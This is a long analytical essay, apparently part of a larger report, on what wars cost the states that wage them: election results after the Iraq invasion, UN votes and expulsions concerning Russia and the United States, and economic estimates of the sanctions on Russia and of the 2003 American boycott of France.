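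The economist José Montalvo estimated how the 2004 Madrid train bombings affected Spain's general election three days later. Spaniards living abroad had voted before the attack and those at home voted after it, so he compared how each group's vote had changed since earlier elections. He concluded that the attack had a large effect and that the Popular Party would otherwise have won. Emigrants may, however, respond to a campaign differently from people at home. Using survey data, Valentina Bali found that the attack brought out people who often do not vote, along with voters of the centre and left, and persuaded some others to switch their vote.

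If Montalvo is right, the war's unpopularity would not have defeated the government without both the attack, which many Spaniards connected with Iraq, and the belief of many that the government was misleading them. Spain did then withdraw its troops from Iraq, which hurt the United States, but that depended on an attack that no one could have forecast from the polls.

Tony Blair won a third term in Britain in May 2005, but Labour's share of the vote fell from about 41 per cent to 35, and its majority in the House of Commons fell from more than 160 seats to 66. The Liberal Democrats, who had opposed the war, gained votes and seats. Iraq probably reduced Labour's support, but governments usually lose votes after eight years in office. The Conservatives had backed the invasion, so voters could not punish Blair by electing an anti-war government.

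**Australia, October 2004 and November 2007.** John Howard sent troops to the invasion and was re-elected the next year with a larger majority, against an opponent who had promised to bring them home by Christmas. In 2007 he lost the election to Kevin Rudd, and also lost his own seat in parliament. The war was more unpopular by then, and Rudd had promised to withdraw the combat troops. But Howard had been in office for more than eleven years, and his labour laws were at the centre of the campaign.

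In Italy's April 2006 election, Silvio Berlusconi, who had supported the war and sent soldiers after the invasion, lost the lower-house vote to Romano Prodi by about 25,000 out of some 38 million ballots. The margin was so small that almost any issue could have decided the result, including Iraq and the stagnant economy. The outcome made little difference to Washington because Berlusconi's government had already announced that the troops would leave by the end of the year.

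Gerhard Schröder is the best example of a leader who benefited from opposing the war. He had trailed for months in the 2002 German campaign, but after he ruled out German participation in the war, his Social Democrats finished about 6,000 votes ahead of the Christian Democrats in that September's election. Floods along the Elbe in August also helped him by letting him appear as an energetic manager in a crisis. In September 2005, after a campaign dominated by unemployment, he narrowly lost to Angela Merkel, even though she had been much friendlier to Washington over Iraq.

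Among the leaders who joined the war, Blair and Howard won their next elections, and the parties of Aznar and Berlusconi lost theirs. Only Spain's new government quickly withdrew troops that would probably otherwise have stayed.

### American votes and American casualties

Bush was re-elected in November 2004 with a larger share of the vote than in 2000, but the political scientist David Karol and the economist Edward Miguel argued that the war had hurt him. They compared the change in his vote since 2000 across the American states and found that he did worse where more of a state's soldiers had been killed or wounded. They estimated that without the roughly 10,000 American casualties by election day, he would have won nearly 2 percentage points more of the national vote and carried several more states.

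Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen studied the Senate elections of November 2006, when the Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress. They found that Republican candidates' vote share had fallen further since 2000 in states and counties with higher Iraq war casualty rates.

These studies have an advantage over the European cases because they compare many places that voted on the same day. But they measure only the part of the effect that varies from place to place. If the war made Americans everywhere more inclined to rally to Bush, or more tired of him, a comparison between states would miss it, and the national estimate would be wrong by that amount. The studies also don't isolate any effect of the war's disputed legality, since casualties in a war approved by the Security Council would presumably have lost the president votes too. And these losses came from American voters reacting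 to the war's casualties, not from penalties imposed by other countries.

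## UN votes and expulsions: the institutional record on Russia and the United States

Voters who dislike a war have to wait for an election, but governments can vote against the attacker at the United Nations or remove it from a shared organization within days. Russia has lost several seats this way since 2014. The United States has lost none because of a war, although the UN General Assembly has condemned both countries by large margins.

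### The General Assembly on Russia

The General Assembly can take up a war in an emergency special session when a veto has blocked the Security Council. Ukraine's supporters used this procedure within days of Russia's veto in February 2022. A resolution there needs support from two-thirds of the states that vote, and abstentions don't count (Fortune, 2022), so a government can avoid taking sides without endangering the resolution. The table gives the main votes on Russia since it took Crimea.

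| Date | What the text did | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Called the Crimean referendum invalid | 100 | 11 | 58 |
| March 2022 | Deplored the invasion and demanded withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| October 2022 | Condemned the annexation of four more regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| November 2022 | Called for reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
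| February 2023 | Demanded withdrawal and a just peace | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| February 2025 | Repeated the demand for withdrawal | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| December 2025 | Condemned abuses in occupied territory | 79 | 16 | 73 |
| February 2026 | Called for a ceasefire and the return of captives | 107 | 12 | 51 |

The UN General Assembly's *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (2014) and *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022) list how each country voted on Crimea and on the invasion. In March 2022, 32 states that had abstained over Crimea, including Brazil, Egypt and Kenya, voted to condemn the invasion, as did 15 that had not voted in 2014, including Israel, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Only six states that had supported Ukraine over Crimea did not vote to condemn the invasion. Of the 11 states that had voted against the 2014 resolution, seven abstained or did not vote in 2022.

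Friendships and arms contracts had not changed nearly that much in eight years. The breach was far larger in 2022, when Russia sent armoured columns towards Kyiv, than in 2014, when it took Crimea with little bloodshed. The illegality and outcomes accounts both predict the stronger reaction, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them, but it counts against a pure alignment account.

A few votes came from diplomats whose governments no longer held power. Diplomats of the Afghan and Myanmar governments overthrown in 2021 still held their countries' seats, and both countries' votes went to Ukraine.

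### Wording and the American reversal

Support fell from 141 votes to 93 in the five weeks after the first resolution, even though investigators had just found the bodies of murdered civilians in Bucha. The April resolution suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, and many governments willing to condemn the invasion did not want to impose a penalty. Support dropped in the same way that autumn. According to the UN General Assembly's *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (2022), Bangladesh, Iraq and Senegal, which had all abstained in March, voted in October to condemn the annexations. A month later, the call for reparations received 49 fewer votes than that condemnation.

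In *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster*, a study for the Dutch institute Clingendael, Wessel and Deen (2026) examined 11 UN votes and described a decline in support from 141 states in March 2022 to 79 in December 2025. That comparison exaggerates the decline because the December 2025 text dealt with human rights in occupied territory. A resolution on a similar subject had received only about 80 votes in December 2022, two months after 143 states had condemned the annexations. Wessel and Deen recognize that narrower texts get fewer votes, but still find a decline without them. The fairest comparison is between the February 2023 and February 2025 resolutions, which both demanded withdrawal. Support fell by 48 votes between them.

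The United States caused part of that loss. By February 2025 President Trump had opened talks with Russia without Ukraine or Europe. The United Nations' *General Assembly Upholds Ukraine's Territorial Integrity* records that Washington asked Ukraine to withdraw its resolution and proposed a rival one, which called for a swift end to the war without mentioning that Russia had invaded. The United States voted against Ukraine's text. European governments then amended the American text to mention the invasion and Ukraine's borders, and the Assembly adopted it by 93 votes to 8, with the United States abstaining on its own resolution. On the same day Russia blocked similar amendments in the Security Council, which passed the American text unchanged by 10 votes to none, with five European members, including Britain and France, abstaining (United Nations, 2025).

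Israel, Hungary, the Marshall Islands and Palau joined the United States in voting against Ukraine's resolution, and several other states that had always supported Ukraine abstained. Wessel and Deen call these states "US followers", but say they cannot tell whether the states obeyed Washington or did not want to choose between it and Kyiv. The American reversal probably does not explain the whole decline in support for Ukraine, because Wessel and Deen found the largest drop between February 2023 and July 2024, when the Biden administration still supported Ukraine. However, the July resolution was one of the narrower ones, about the safety of nuclear plants.

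The reversal cut the share of world output produced by the states voting for Ukraine from about three-quarters in the earlier votes to about half in February 2025. Those states never accounted for most of the world's population, because India and China abstained.

In February 2026 the count recovered to 107, when Ukraine's foreign ministry had hoped for a little over 90 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The new text put a ceasefire first and called for the release of prisoners and the return of deported children. The United States abstained this time. Its delegate welcomed the call for a ceasefire but thought that some of the language would distract from negotiations (United Nations, *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*, 2026). The American delegation had wanted a separate vote on the paragraphs about territorial integrity and international law, which could have led to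 their removal (Arab News, *US abstains in UN vote voicing support for Ukraine*, 2026). The Assembly refused by 69 votes to 11, with 62 abstentions (Ukrainska Pravda, *US abstains from vote on UN resolution supporting lasting peace in Ukraine*, 2026). Because the wording and the American position changed together, it is impossible to tell how many of the 14 extra votes came from each.

### Afghanistan, Grenada, Panama and Iraq

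The Assembly had condemned invasions by both superpowers before. Its membership has grown since then, so the share of members in favour is a better basis for comparison than the number of votes.

| Invasion | Date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of all members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | January 1980 | 104 | 18 | 18 | 68% |
| United States in Grenada | November 1983 | 108 | 9 | 27 | 68% |
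| United States in Panama | December 1989 | 75 | 20 | 40 | 47% |
| Russia in Crimea | March 2014 | 100 | 11 | 58 | 52% |
| Russia in Ukraine | March 2022 | 141 | 5 | 35 | 73% |
| United States in Iraq | No vote | – | – | – | – |

The United States thus did as badly in the General Assembly over Grenada as the Soviet Union did over Afghanistan. Both American invasions succeeded quickly, but the Assembly voted within nine days of each landing, so their success can have had little influence on the votes. The votes had little effect. President Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Grenada vote had not upset his breakfast, and no international organization suspended the United States over either invasion.

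While Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan, the UN General Assembly voted on the war nearly every year, and the number of states voting against the Soviet Union rose to 123 by 1987. Support for Ukraine declined after 2023, but that does not have to happen to the victim of a long war.

No UN resolution condemned the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but this had little to do with approval. Most speakers in the Security Council's March 2003 debate condemned the invasion, and Arab and non-aligned states then discussed an emergency session of the General Assembly. None of them brought a resolution to a vote. Washington had reportedly told governments that it would regard such a session as directed against the United States. A resolution would probably have passed if any state had been willing to sponsor it. A count of UN condemnations would therefore show no diplomatic damage from the invasion, even though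 opposition to the war was very widespread that year.

### The Security Council on Iran, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which Bahrain had introduced on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan. Iran had been bombing these countries, and the resolution condemned the attacks as a breach of international law and demanded that Iran stop them. It passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026). The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, and Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the Council, as AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported.

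The Russian draft urged all parties to stop fighting, without naming any of them. It received four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). Dawn listed Russia, China, Pakistan and Somalia in favour and the United States and Latvia against. It also reported that the United States had vetoed the draft, but the draft was five votes short of the required nine and would have failed even without the American vote against it.

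Resolution 2817 was defensible on its own terms, but the abstentions on the Russian draft are more revealing. Britain, France and even Denmark, which was in its own dispute with Washington over Greenland, did not vote for a ceasefire call that blamed nobody. They may have been protecting their relations with the United States, or they may have objected to the sponsor. Latvia's ambassador did so openly, saying that she agreed with the text but that Russia was violating the same principles every day. In February 2022, 11 of the 15 members had voted for the draft that deplored the Russian invasion. A neutral state's draft criticizing the American strikes would have been a fairer test of how far alignment protected the United States, but the Council did not vote on one that day.

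Bahrain's position also changed with its circumstances. On 24 February it explained to the Assembly that the Gulf states were abstaining on Ukraine because negotiations were continuing. Fifteen days later it asked the Council to condemn in the strongest terms attacks on the Gulf states.

### What predicts a state's vote

Several studies have looked for what distinguishes the states that did not condemn Russia. *The Driving Factors behind UN Votes on Russia's Ukraine Invasion* (Farzanegan and Gholipour, 2023) examines the resolution of 2 March 2022 and finds that a state was more likely to favour Russia if it had a defence cooperation agreement with Moscow, received Russian aid, had a history of leftist governments or had a political system similar to Russia's. States that had once fought the Soviet Union were less likely to favour Russia. Only four states besides Russia voted against the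 resolution, so results like these depend on counting abstentions as support for Russia, and many of the abstaining governments would dispute that.

Nearly 90 per cent of the states that bought more weapons from the United States than from Russia supported Ukraine in the UN vote of February 2023, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Less than 20 per cent of the states that bought more from Russia did. Good Authority cautioned that the weapons may not cause the votes, because countries that buy Russian arms are usually close to Russia in other ways. A statistical memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, attributed some of the votes of March and April 2022 to Russian arms sales, foreign aid and propaganda. Bruegel's *What really influences United Nations voting on Ukraine?* notes that earlier research, mostly about support for the United States and China, had found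 that trade and aid influenced UN votes most.

Syria and Niger changed their votes after changes of government, not because of Russia's conduct in Ukraine, and they show the effect of alignment better than the regressions do. Syria voted with Russia in 2014, 2022 and 2023, then moved to a neutral position after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, Moscow's client, in December 2024. Wessel and Deen place Niger among states that generally abstained at first, but the UN General Assembly's *Principles of the Charter of the United Nations* (2023) shows it still voting for Ukraine in February 2023. Soldiers overthrew Niger's elected government that July and turned to Moscow for help, and by February 2026 Niger was voting against Ukraine's resolution.

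Alignment therefore predicts fairly well which states will refuse to condemn an attacker. It is less useful for predicting how many will, since the 47 states that moved to Ukraine's side between 2014 and 2022 had mostly kept their old partners. Governments also abstained for other reasons, such as grain prices and distrust of the West.

### The seats Russia lost

The first organization to exclude Russia was also the least formal. In March 2014 the other members of the Group of Eight, a club of large industrial countries, cancelled the summit Russia was to host in Sochi and met without it in Brussels. The group had no treaty, staff or budget, so Russia lost a prestigious event and a regular private meeting with Western leaders. It could still meet those leaders separately, and Angela Merkel and the French president, François Hollande, met Putin in Normandy the day after the Brussels summit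 ended. Trump has several times called the exclusion a mistake, but the other members did not agree to readmit Russia.

Russia had more to lose at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. In April 2014 its Parliamentary Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. The delegation stopped attending, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year, some 7 per cent of the budget. By 2019 the organization was short of money, and many members feared that Russia would leave and deprive its citizens of access to the European Court of Human Rights. That June the Assembly restored the delegation's rights by 118 votes to 62, although Russia had made no concession on Crimea.

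The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, a day after Moscow announced it was leaving. Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until that September, and the European Court of Human Rights can still judge what it did before then. But people in Russia cannot complain to the Court about anything that has happened since. About a quarter of the Court's pending cases at the end of 2021 were against Russia. Most of the loss fell on Russians who wanted to sue their own state, while the government got rid of a court that had often ruled against it and soon passed a law refusing to carry out its new judgments.

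The UN Human Rights Council has 47 members, which the General Assembly elects for three years. The Assembly suspended Russia in April 2022, which took away its one vote on the Council for the remaining 21 months of its term, and Russia resigned the same day. It ran for a new term in October 2023 and lost to Bulgaria and Albania, with 83 votes to their 160 and 123. Only six other states had voted with Russia in public that February, but 83 voted in the secret ballot to give it back a seat, so the public votes overstate its isolation. Russia also failed to win re-election to the governing councils of the UN agencies for civil aviation in 2022 and shipping in 2023.

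Russia's exclusion from sport reached a much larger audience. FIFA, football's world governing body, had let Russia host the 2018 World Cup four years after it annexed Crimea. On 28 February 2022, after Poland refused to play Russia in a World Cup qualifier the next month, FIFA and its European counterpart, UEFA, suspended Russian teams. Russia missed the 2022 World Cup and the qualifiers for the 2026 one, and UEFA moved the 2022 Champions League final from St Petersburg to Paris. Only 15 Russians competed at the 2024 Paris Olympics, as neutrals without a flag or anthem, compared with more than 300 in Tokyo three years earlier. The war was not the only cause of this loss, because doping penalties had already deprived the Russian team of its flag and anthem in Tokyo.

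Some sports have let Russia return while the war continues. The members of the International Paralympic Committee voted in September 2025 to end its suspension, and the International Judo Federation gave Russian athletes back their flag and anthem that November. A small Russian team competed under its own flag at the Winter Paralympics in March 2026.

### The seats Russia kept

Russia kept its permanent seat on the Security Council and still uses the veto. In September 2026 Russia and China blocked an American-backed panel of experts that would have monitored sanctions on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of every veto to debate it, but it cannot overturn the veto.

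That veto was also a small loss for the United States. China's delegate blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and on two rounds of strikes against Iran during negotiations. China had criticized American pressure on Iran for years and might well have opposed the panel anyway, but the strikes gave it a respectable reason.

Russia also remained in the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the G20, a larger group of major economies. President Joe Biden said in 2022 that Russia should leave the G20, but Indonesia, that year's host, still invited Putin. Putin has stayed away from the leaders' summits and sent ministers. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe makes decisions by consensus, so Russia could still stop Estonia from chairing it in 2024.

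Voting rules explain these results better than the gravity of the breach does. Russia lost seats where its opponents could outvote it or meet without it, and kept them where it had a veto or where large neutral countries had to agree. The United States also has a veto in the Security Council, and it has further protection in bodies where a majority could act against it. The Council of Europe readmitted Russia's delegation in 2019 partly to recover Russia's contribution, 7 per cent of its budget. The United States is assessed 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and in 2018 it left the Human Rights Council voluntarily.

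## Economic estimates: the 2003 quarrel and the sanctions on Russia

Lost trade and credit can be valued in money, unlike a lost seat on the Human Rights Council, and economists have tried to estimate them for Russia since 2014 and for the 2003 quarrel between the United States and France. Their estimates of how much sanctions shrank Russia's economy after it annexed Crimea range from no detectable effect to almost a tenth. Much of that range comes from different methods of estimating how the economy would have done without sanctions.

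### How the estimates are made

Some economists use past data to model how a whole economy's output responds to the oil price, foreign credit and government spending, then run the model with and without sanctions while holding the oil price fixed. Gurvich and Prilepskiy did this in *The impact of financial sanctions on the Russian economy*. Pestova and Mamonov (2019), in *Should we care?*, used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each variable depends on the recent past of all the variables. They projected the Russian economy from the fall in the oil price alone, then from the oil price together with the drop in Russian companies' foreign debt, and used the difference to estimate the effect of sanctions. Both studies rely on relationships from years when no government had cut large Russian banks off from Western credit, and those relationships may not have held afterwards.

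Barseghyan (2019), in *Sanctions and counter-sanctions*, applied the synthetic control method to Russia. The method weights unsanctioned countries so that their combined record matches Russia's before 2014, then uses their later growth to estimate how Russia would have grown without sanctions. It needs no model of how an economy works, but its weak point is the choice of countries. Frants (2024), in *Measuring the impact of economic sanctions on the Russian economy*, considered this choice the most problematic step in the Russian case. Few unsanctioned countries are both large and heavily dependent on oil and gas.

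Other researchers compare sanctioned companies with similar companies that were not sanctioned. In an invented example, if revenue falls by 30 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, the estimated effect is the difference, 25 percentage points. A shock that hits all the companies equally, such as a recession, does not distort this estimate. But the estimate leaves out any harm that sanctions do to every company, so it cannot be converted directly into a loss of national output.

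Studies of trade usually start from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and barriers such as distance. Crozet and Hinz (2020), in *Friendly fire*, used a model of this type to estimate how much Russia and 37 other countries would have exported without the dispute over Ukraine.

### How cheap oil can look like a sanctions effect

The price of Russian crude fell by almost half between June 2014 and early 2015, according to *Economic Sanctions on Russia and Their Effects* (Korhonen, 2019). The most serious sanctions of that period took effect in July and August 2014. Oil and gas brought in about two-thirds of Russia's earnings from goods exports and half of federal taxes, so a simple comparison of Russia before and after that summer measures the combined effect of the sanctions and the fall in oil prices.

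Gurvich and Prilepskiy's forecasts of Russian output in 2017 show how large the mistake can be. The forecasts cover four cases, with oil at $100 or near $50 a barrel and with or without financial sanctions. The table rescales them so that output with $100 oil and no sanctions equals 100.

| | No sanctions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Oil at $100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Oil near $50 | 92.9 | 90.7 |

Russia faced both cheap oil and sanctions, so an observer would have seen 90.7. If he had expected 100 and knew only about the sanctions, he would blame them for a loss of more than 9 per cent. But cheap oil alone would have lowered the figure to 92.9, so the sanctions explain only the further drop to 90.7, which is 2.4 per cent. His estimate would be almost four times as large as it should be.

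Even a perfect model could not fully separate the effects of sanctions and cheap oil. The same sanctions reduce output by 2.4 per cent when oil is cheap but by 1.5 per cent at $100 a barrel. They keep about the same number of dollars out of Russia in both cases, but cheap oil weakens the rouble and shrinks the economy in dollar terms, so the missing dollars matter more. The two shocks cause the difference together, and there is no neutral way to divide it between them.

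A badly chosen synthetic control can lead researchers to attribute the effects of lower oil prices to sanctions. BOFIT (2019), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that Russia grew by 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018, while other large emerging economies and eleven newer EU members averaged more than 3 per cent. Most of those countries import oil and gained from the lower price. If they made up the synthetic control for Russia, the estimated effect of sanctions would include both their gain and Russia's loss from the lower price.

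### Estimates for the years after Crimea

The sanctions of March 2014 were mild, mainly travel bans and asset freezes for particular people and companies. Western governments went much further that summer, after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. They imposed sectoral sanctions, which restrict whole parts of an economy. These stopped Russia's main state banks and several oil and arms companies from raising long-term money in the West, and banned exports of arms and some oil equipment to Russia. Russia responded by banning imports of many Western foods.

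The International Monetary Fund has published two rather different assessments. In *Cheaper Oil And Sanctions Weigh On Russia's Growth Outlook* (2015), it put the initial loss from sanctions, including Russia's own food ban, at 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP and warned that the cumulative loss could reach 9 per cent. In *Russian Federation 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2019), it found that Russia's annual growth over five years had been more than 2 percentage points below what forecasters expected in 2013. Sanctions and cheap oil together explained about 0.8 points of that annual shortfall. BOFIT attributes 0.2 points to sanctions and 0.6 to oil, which implies that sanctions reduced output by about 1 per cent over the five years.

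Anders Åslund and Maria Snegovaya gave the highest well-known estimate in a 2021 policy paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They thought sanctions might have cut Russian growth by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year. Konstantin Kholodilin and Aleksei Netšunajev found no statistically significant effect on Russian GDP, but they did find that sanctions had weakened the rouble.

| Study | Period | Method | Estimated effect on Russia |
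|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2015 | Short and medium term from 2014 | Economic models | GDP 1–1.5% lower at first, cumulative loss of up to 9% |
| Gurvich and Prilepskiy | 2014–17 | Scenarios, financial sanctions only | GDP 2.4% lower by 2017 |
| Pestova and Mamonov | 2014–15 | Vector autoregression | GDP 1.2% lower by the end of 2015 |
| Kholodilin and Netšunajev | 2014–16 | Vector autoregression | No statistically significant effect on GDP |
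| Barseghyan | 2014–17 | Synthetic control | GDP per head 1.5% lower on average |
| IMF, 2019 | 2014–18 | Two global models | Growth 0.2 points lower a year |
| Åslund and Snegovaya | From 2014 | Assessment for a think tank | Growth 2.5–3 points lower a year |
| Ahn and Ludema | From 2014 | Comparison of firms | Sanctioned firms' revenue a quarter lower, assets about half |
| Crozet and Hinz | 2014–15 | Trade model | Exports $53 billion (7.4%) lower |

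Some of the disagreement is over whether to count the loss in a single year or the total over several. Gurvich and Prilepskiy found that GDP would be 2.4 per cent lower in 2017, and that the losses over all four years would add up to 6 per cent of one year's GDP. They complained that the IMF had not said how long its "medium term" was. If the IMF's 9 per cent was also a total over several years, the two estimates are much closer than they look.

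Assumptions about productivity matter more. The IMF's larger figure depends on assuming that years without Western capital and technology would make Russian companies less efficient, and the Fund warned that its results were very uncertain. Gurvich and Prilepskiy left out such effects because they expected them to be small for the first few years. They cite a Russian study by Alexander Shirov and colleagues that put the direct impact at 8 to 10 per cent of GDP before any measures to compensate for it.

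Gurvich and Prilepskiy estimated that sanctions would keep some $280 billion of foreign capital out of Russia between 2014 and 2017. Much of this was money that companies not under sanctions could no longer borrow or attract because investors were nervous. The gross figure overstates the damage, because Russian banks and companies repaid debts with foreign assets they already owned and sent less money abroad, which reduced the net loss to between $160 billion and $170 billion.

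The recession also turned out smaller than economists had thought, so those writing in 2015 were trying to explain a larger fall in output than the one that occurred. In August 2015 the IMF expected Russian output to fall by 3.4 per cent that year, and the final official figure was 2.3 per cent. Korhonen points out that such revisions make the early studies hard to compare with later ones.

Åslund and Snegovaya's estimate is hard to reconcile with the IMF's figures. From 2014 to 2018 the entire shortfall against earlier forecasts was a little over 2 points a year, so a sanctions effect of 2.5 points or more would leave none of it attributable to the oil price. The IMF's 0.2 points may be somewhat low, because it excludes 0.3 points that the Fund attributed to the financial markets and to the government's response, such as higher interest rates and lower spending. If sanctions caused a quarter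 of those 0.3 points, in line with their share of the original shock, their total effect would still be under 0.3 points a year. A loss of between 1 and 2.5 per cent of GDP by 2017 or 2018 fits most of the evidence.

The companies on the sanctions lists suffered far more than the Russian economy as a whole. Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema found that these companies lost a quarter of their revenue and about half their assets compared with similar companies, cut staff and were more likely to close. The foreign debt of Russia's banks fell from $214 billion in March 2014 to $74 billion in September 2019. Korhonen says these banks found no replacement for Western lenders, because banks elsewhere feared the US Treasury would blacklist them.

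### What the sanctions cost the countries that imposed them

Crozet and Hinz estimated that by the end of 2015 Russia had lost $53 billion of exports, or 7.4 per cent of its total, and the countries sanctioning it had lost $42 billion, or 0.3 per cent of theirs. Among the sanctioning countries, Germany bore 27 per cent of the lost trade and the United States 0.4 per cent, according to a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists present their research. Washington could therefore press for sanctions at almost no cost to Americans.

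Most of the lost Western sales were of goods that nobody had banned. Crozet and Hinz attribute this mainly to the greater risk of doing business with Russia and rule out a change in Russian tastes. Matěj Bělín and Jan Hanousek found smaller losses. They estimated that the sanctioning countries lost $10.5 billion in exports up to the end of 2016, mostly because of the Russian food ban. Their figure measures only the effect of the bans themselves, so it would leave out a general decline in trade. Angela Cheptea and Carl Gaigné found that even for the foods Russia banned, the ban caused less than half of the fall in EU exports. The weak rouble and poorer Russian consumers explained the rest, and low oil prices caused much of that.

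### The sanctions since 2022

The measures after the full-scale invasion were much larger. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, count 35 sanctioning countries, whose export bans covered goods that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Western governments also froze about half of Russia's foreign exchange reserves and removed its major banks from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

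The frozen reserves amount to roughly $300 billion, about a sixth of Russia's 2021 GDP. They are difficult to compare with a loss of GDP. Russia still owns the money but cannot spend it, and the European Union, where most of it is held, has directed profits earned on it to Ukraine. If Russia never recovers the reserves, it will lose them once, in addition to any output it loses to sanctions each year.

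In April 2022 the IMF predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, and the World Bank predicted a fall of 11.2 per cent. The economy shrank by between 1 and 2 per cent, then grew by more than 3.5 per cent in 2023 and more than 4 per cent in 2024, before slowing sharply in 2025.

The central bank had prevented a run on the banks with very high interest rates and controls on moving money abroad. Sanctions on oil, Russia's main source of income, also came late. The EU's ban on seaborne Russian crude began only in December 2022, after months of high prices. Falling oil prices had made the 2014 sanctions look more damaging than they were, and high prices in 2022 hid part of the damage.

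Government spending has also hidden some of the effect of sanctions. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, reports that direct and indirect fiscal support came to 12 or 13 per cent of GDP over 2022 to 2025, much of it for industries connected with the war. In August 2026 a study reported in the Russian edition of Forbes found that GDP was above the path it would have followed without either sanctions or the extra spending. The Gaidar Institute's *Alexander Firanchuk explained how to assess the impact of sanctions* (2026) gives the economist's view that this does not prove sanctions had stopped working, because the comparison covers everything that happened to Russia at once. Firanchuk expected the stimulus to run out before the sanctions did.

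Simola therefore thinks it more useful to ask whether the sanctions have achieved their particular aims. The results are clearest in three areas.

- **Borrowing.** The Russian government's foreign debt was 70 per cent lower at the end of 2024 than at the end of 2021, and lenders in countries without sanctions have not replaced Western ones.
- **Oil.** Since December 2022 Western companies may ship and insure Russian crude only if it sells below a price cap, initially $60 a barrel. Between 2023 and 2025 Russian oil sold for an average of $14 a barrel less than comparable North Sea oil. On exports of about 5 million barrels of crude a day, that would be some $25 billion a year, a little over 1 per cent of Russian GDP. The real loss is smaller to the extent that Russian crude already sold at a slight discount before the war.
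- **Imports.** The prices of sanctioned goods from China rose 40 to 60 per cent more than those of other Chinese goods, and Russian companies often judged the substitutes to be of lower quality.

Egorov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on companies. They matched the lists of banned products to Russian customs records and to the accounts of more than 2 million firms. Imports of a banned product from the country that had banned it fell by 55 per cent compared with other imports. Goods rerouted through third countries offset about half of this drop, so total imports of the banned products fell by 27 per cent up to the end of 2023. Firms that had bought such goods before the war lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with firms that had not, and firms in science and technology lost about 20 per cent.

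The value of the public contracts these firms won fell by 31 per cent compared with other firms, so the government did not rescue them that way. The decline in business was still visible when Egorov and colleagues added up whole industries, which suggests that competitors did not simply take over the lost sales. Firms whose suppliers or customers had depended on the banned goods lost sales as well. But the study compares firms with one another, so its results are compatible with growth in the economy as a whole. If war spending raised every firm's sales by a fifth, a firm that lost 14 per cent relative to the others would still have grown.

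Antonenko, Pleskachev and Savina (2025), of the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, cite assessments in *Sanctions against Russia* that sanctions have reduced GDP by 1 to 2 per cent a year and could reduce it by 7 to 14 per cent in the long run. Another version of their text, in the institute's *Monitoring of Russia’s Economic Outlook* (2025), describes only a possible slight slowdown of at most 1 or 2 percentage points a year in the short term. Russian institutes have reason to be careful about what they publish on sanctions, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers their estimates. The oil discount alone is large enough to make 1 per cent plausible, although lost income is not the same as lost growth.

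Sanctioning Russia has also been expensive for others, mainly through higher prices. Rios, Barba and Gianmoena (2026), in *Do Sanctions Backfire?*, compared 129 countries from 2000 to 2024 and found that consumer prices in the sanctioning countries rose significantly after 2022, even after allowing for global shocks affecting some countries more than others. They found no robust loss of GDP per head. Governments could therefore sustain the sanctions without a recession at home, but their voters noticed the price of food and fuel.

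The sanctions have mostly tightened. The EU replaced its fixed oil price cap with a floating one in September 2025, and the United States then sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Simola calls this a key advance because early evidence suggested it had cut the volume of Russian oil exports as well as the price. In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russia's reserves open-ended, so that a single member government could no longer end it by refusing to renew it. The EU could still extend its sanctions, as about 40 per cent of its pre-invasion trade with Russia remained free of them when Simola wrote.

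### The American boycott of France in 2003

No government imposed sanctions on the United States over Iraq. The best-known economic reprisals were aimed at France, which many Americans wanted to punish for opposing the war. The share of Americans with a favourable view of France fell from 83 per cent in February 2002 to 35 per cent in March 2003, and commentators called for a boycott of French wine. Most of the research on this episode therefore measures the economic cost to a country of criticizing the attacker.

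Michaels and Zhi (2010), in *Freedom Fries*, estimated that worse attitudes reduced trade between the United States and France by about 9 per cent. They estimated that trade in inputs, the materials and parts that companies buy from one another, fell by about 8 per cent. If that is right, managers as well as shoppers avoided French goods, since consumers do not buy industrial parts.

Michaels and Zhi's estimate shrank as they revised their work. In the July 2007 version, they reported that American imports from France fell by about 15 per cent and exports to France by 8 per cent, relative to trade with other euro countries. A year later they put the overall loss at 10 to 12 per cent. The Dish's *Making The French Pay* (2007) quotes The Economist's claim that France was losing about $5 billion of exports by 2005, a figure that dates from the time of the largest estimate. If imports fell by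 9 per cent instead of 15, the loss would be nearer $3 billion.

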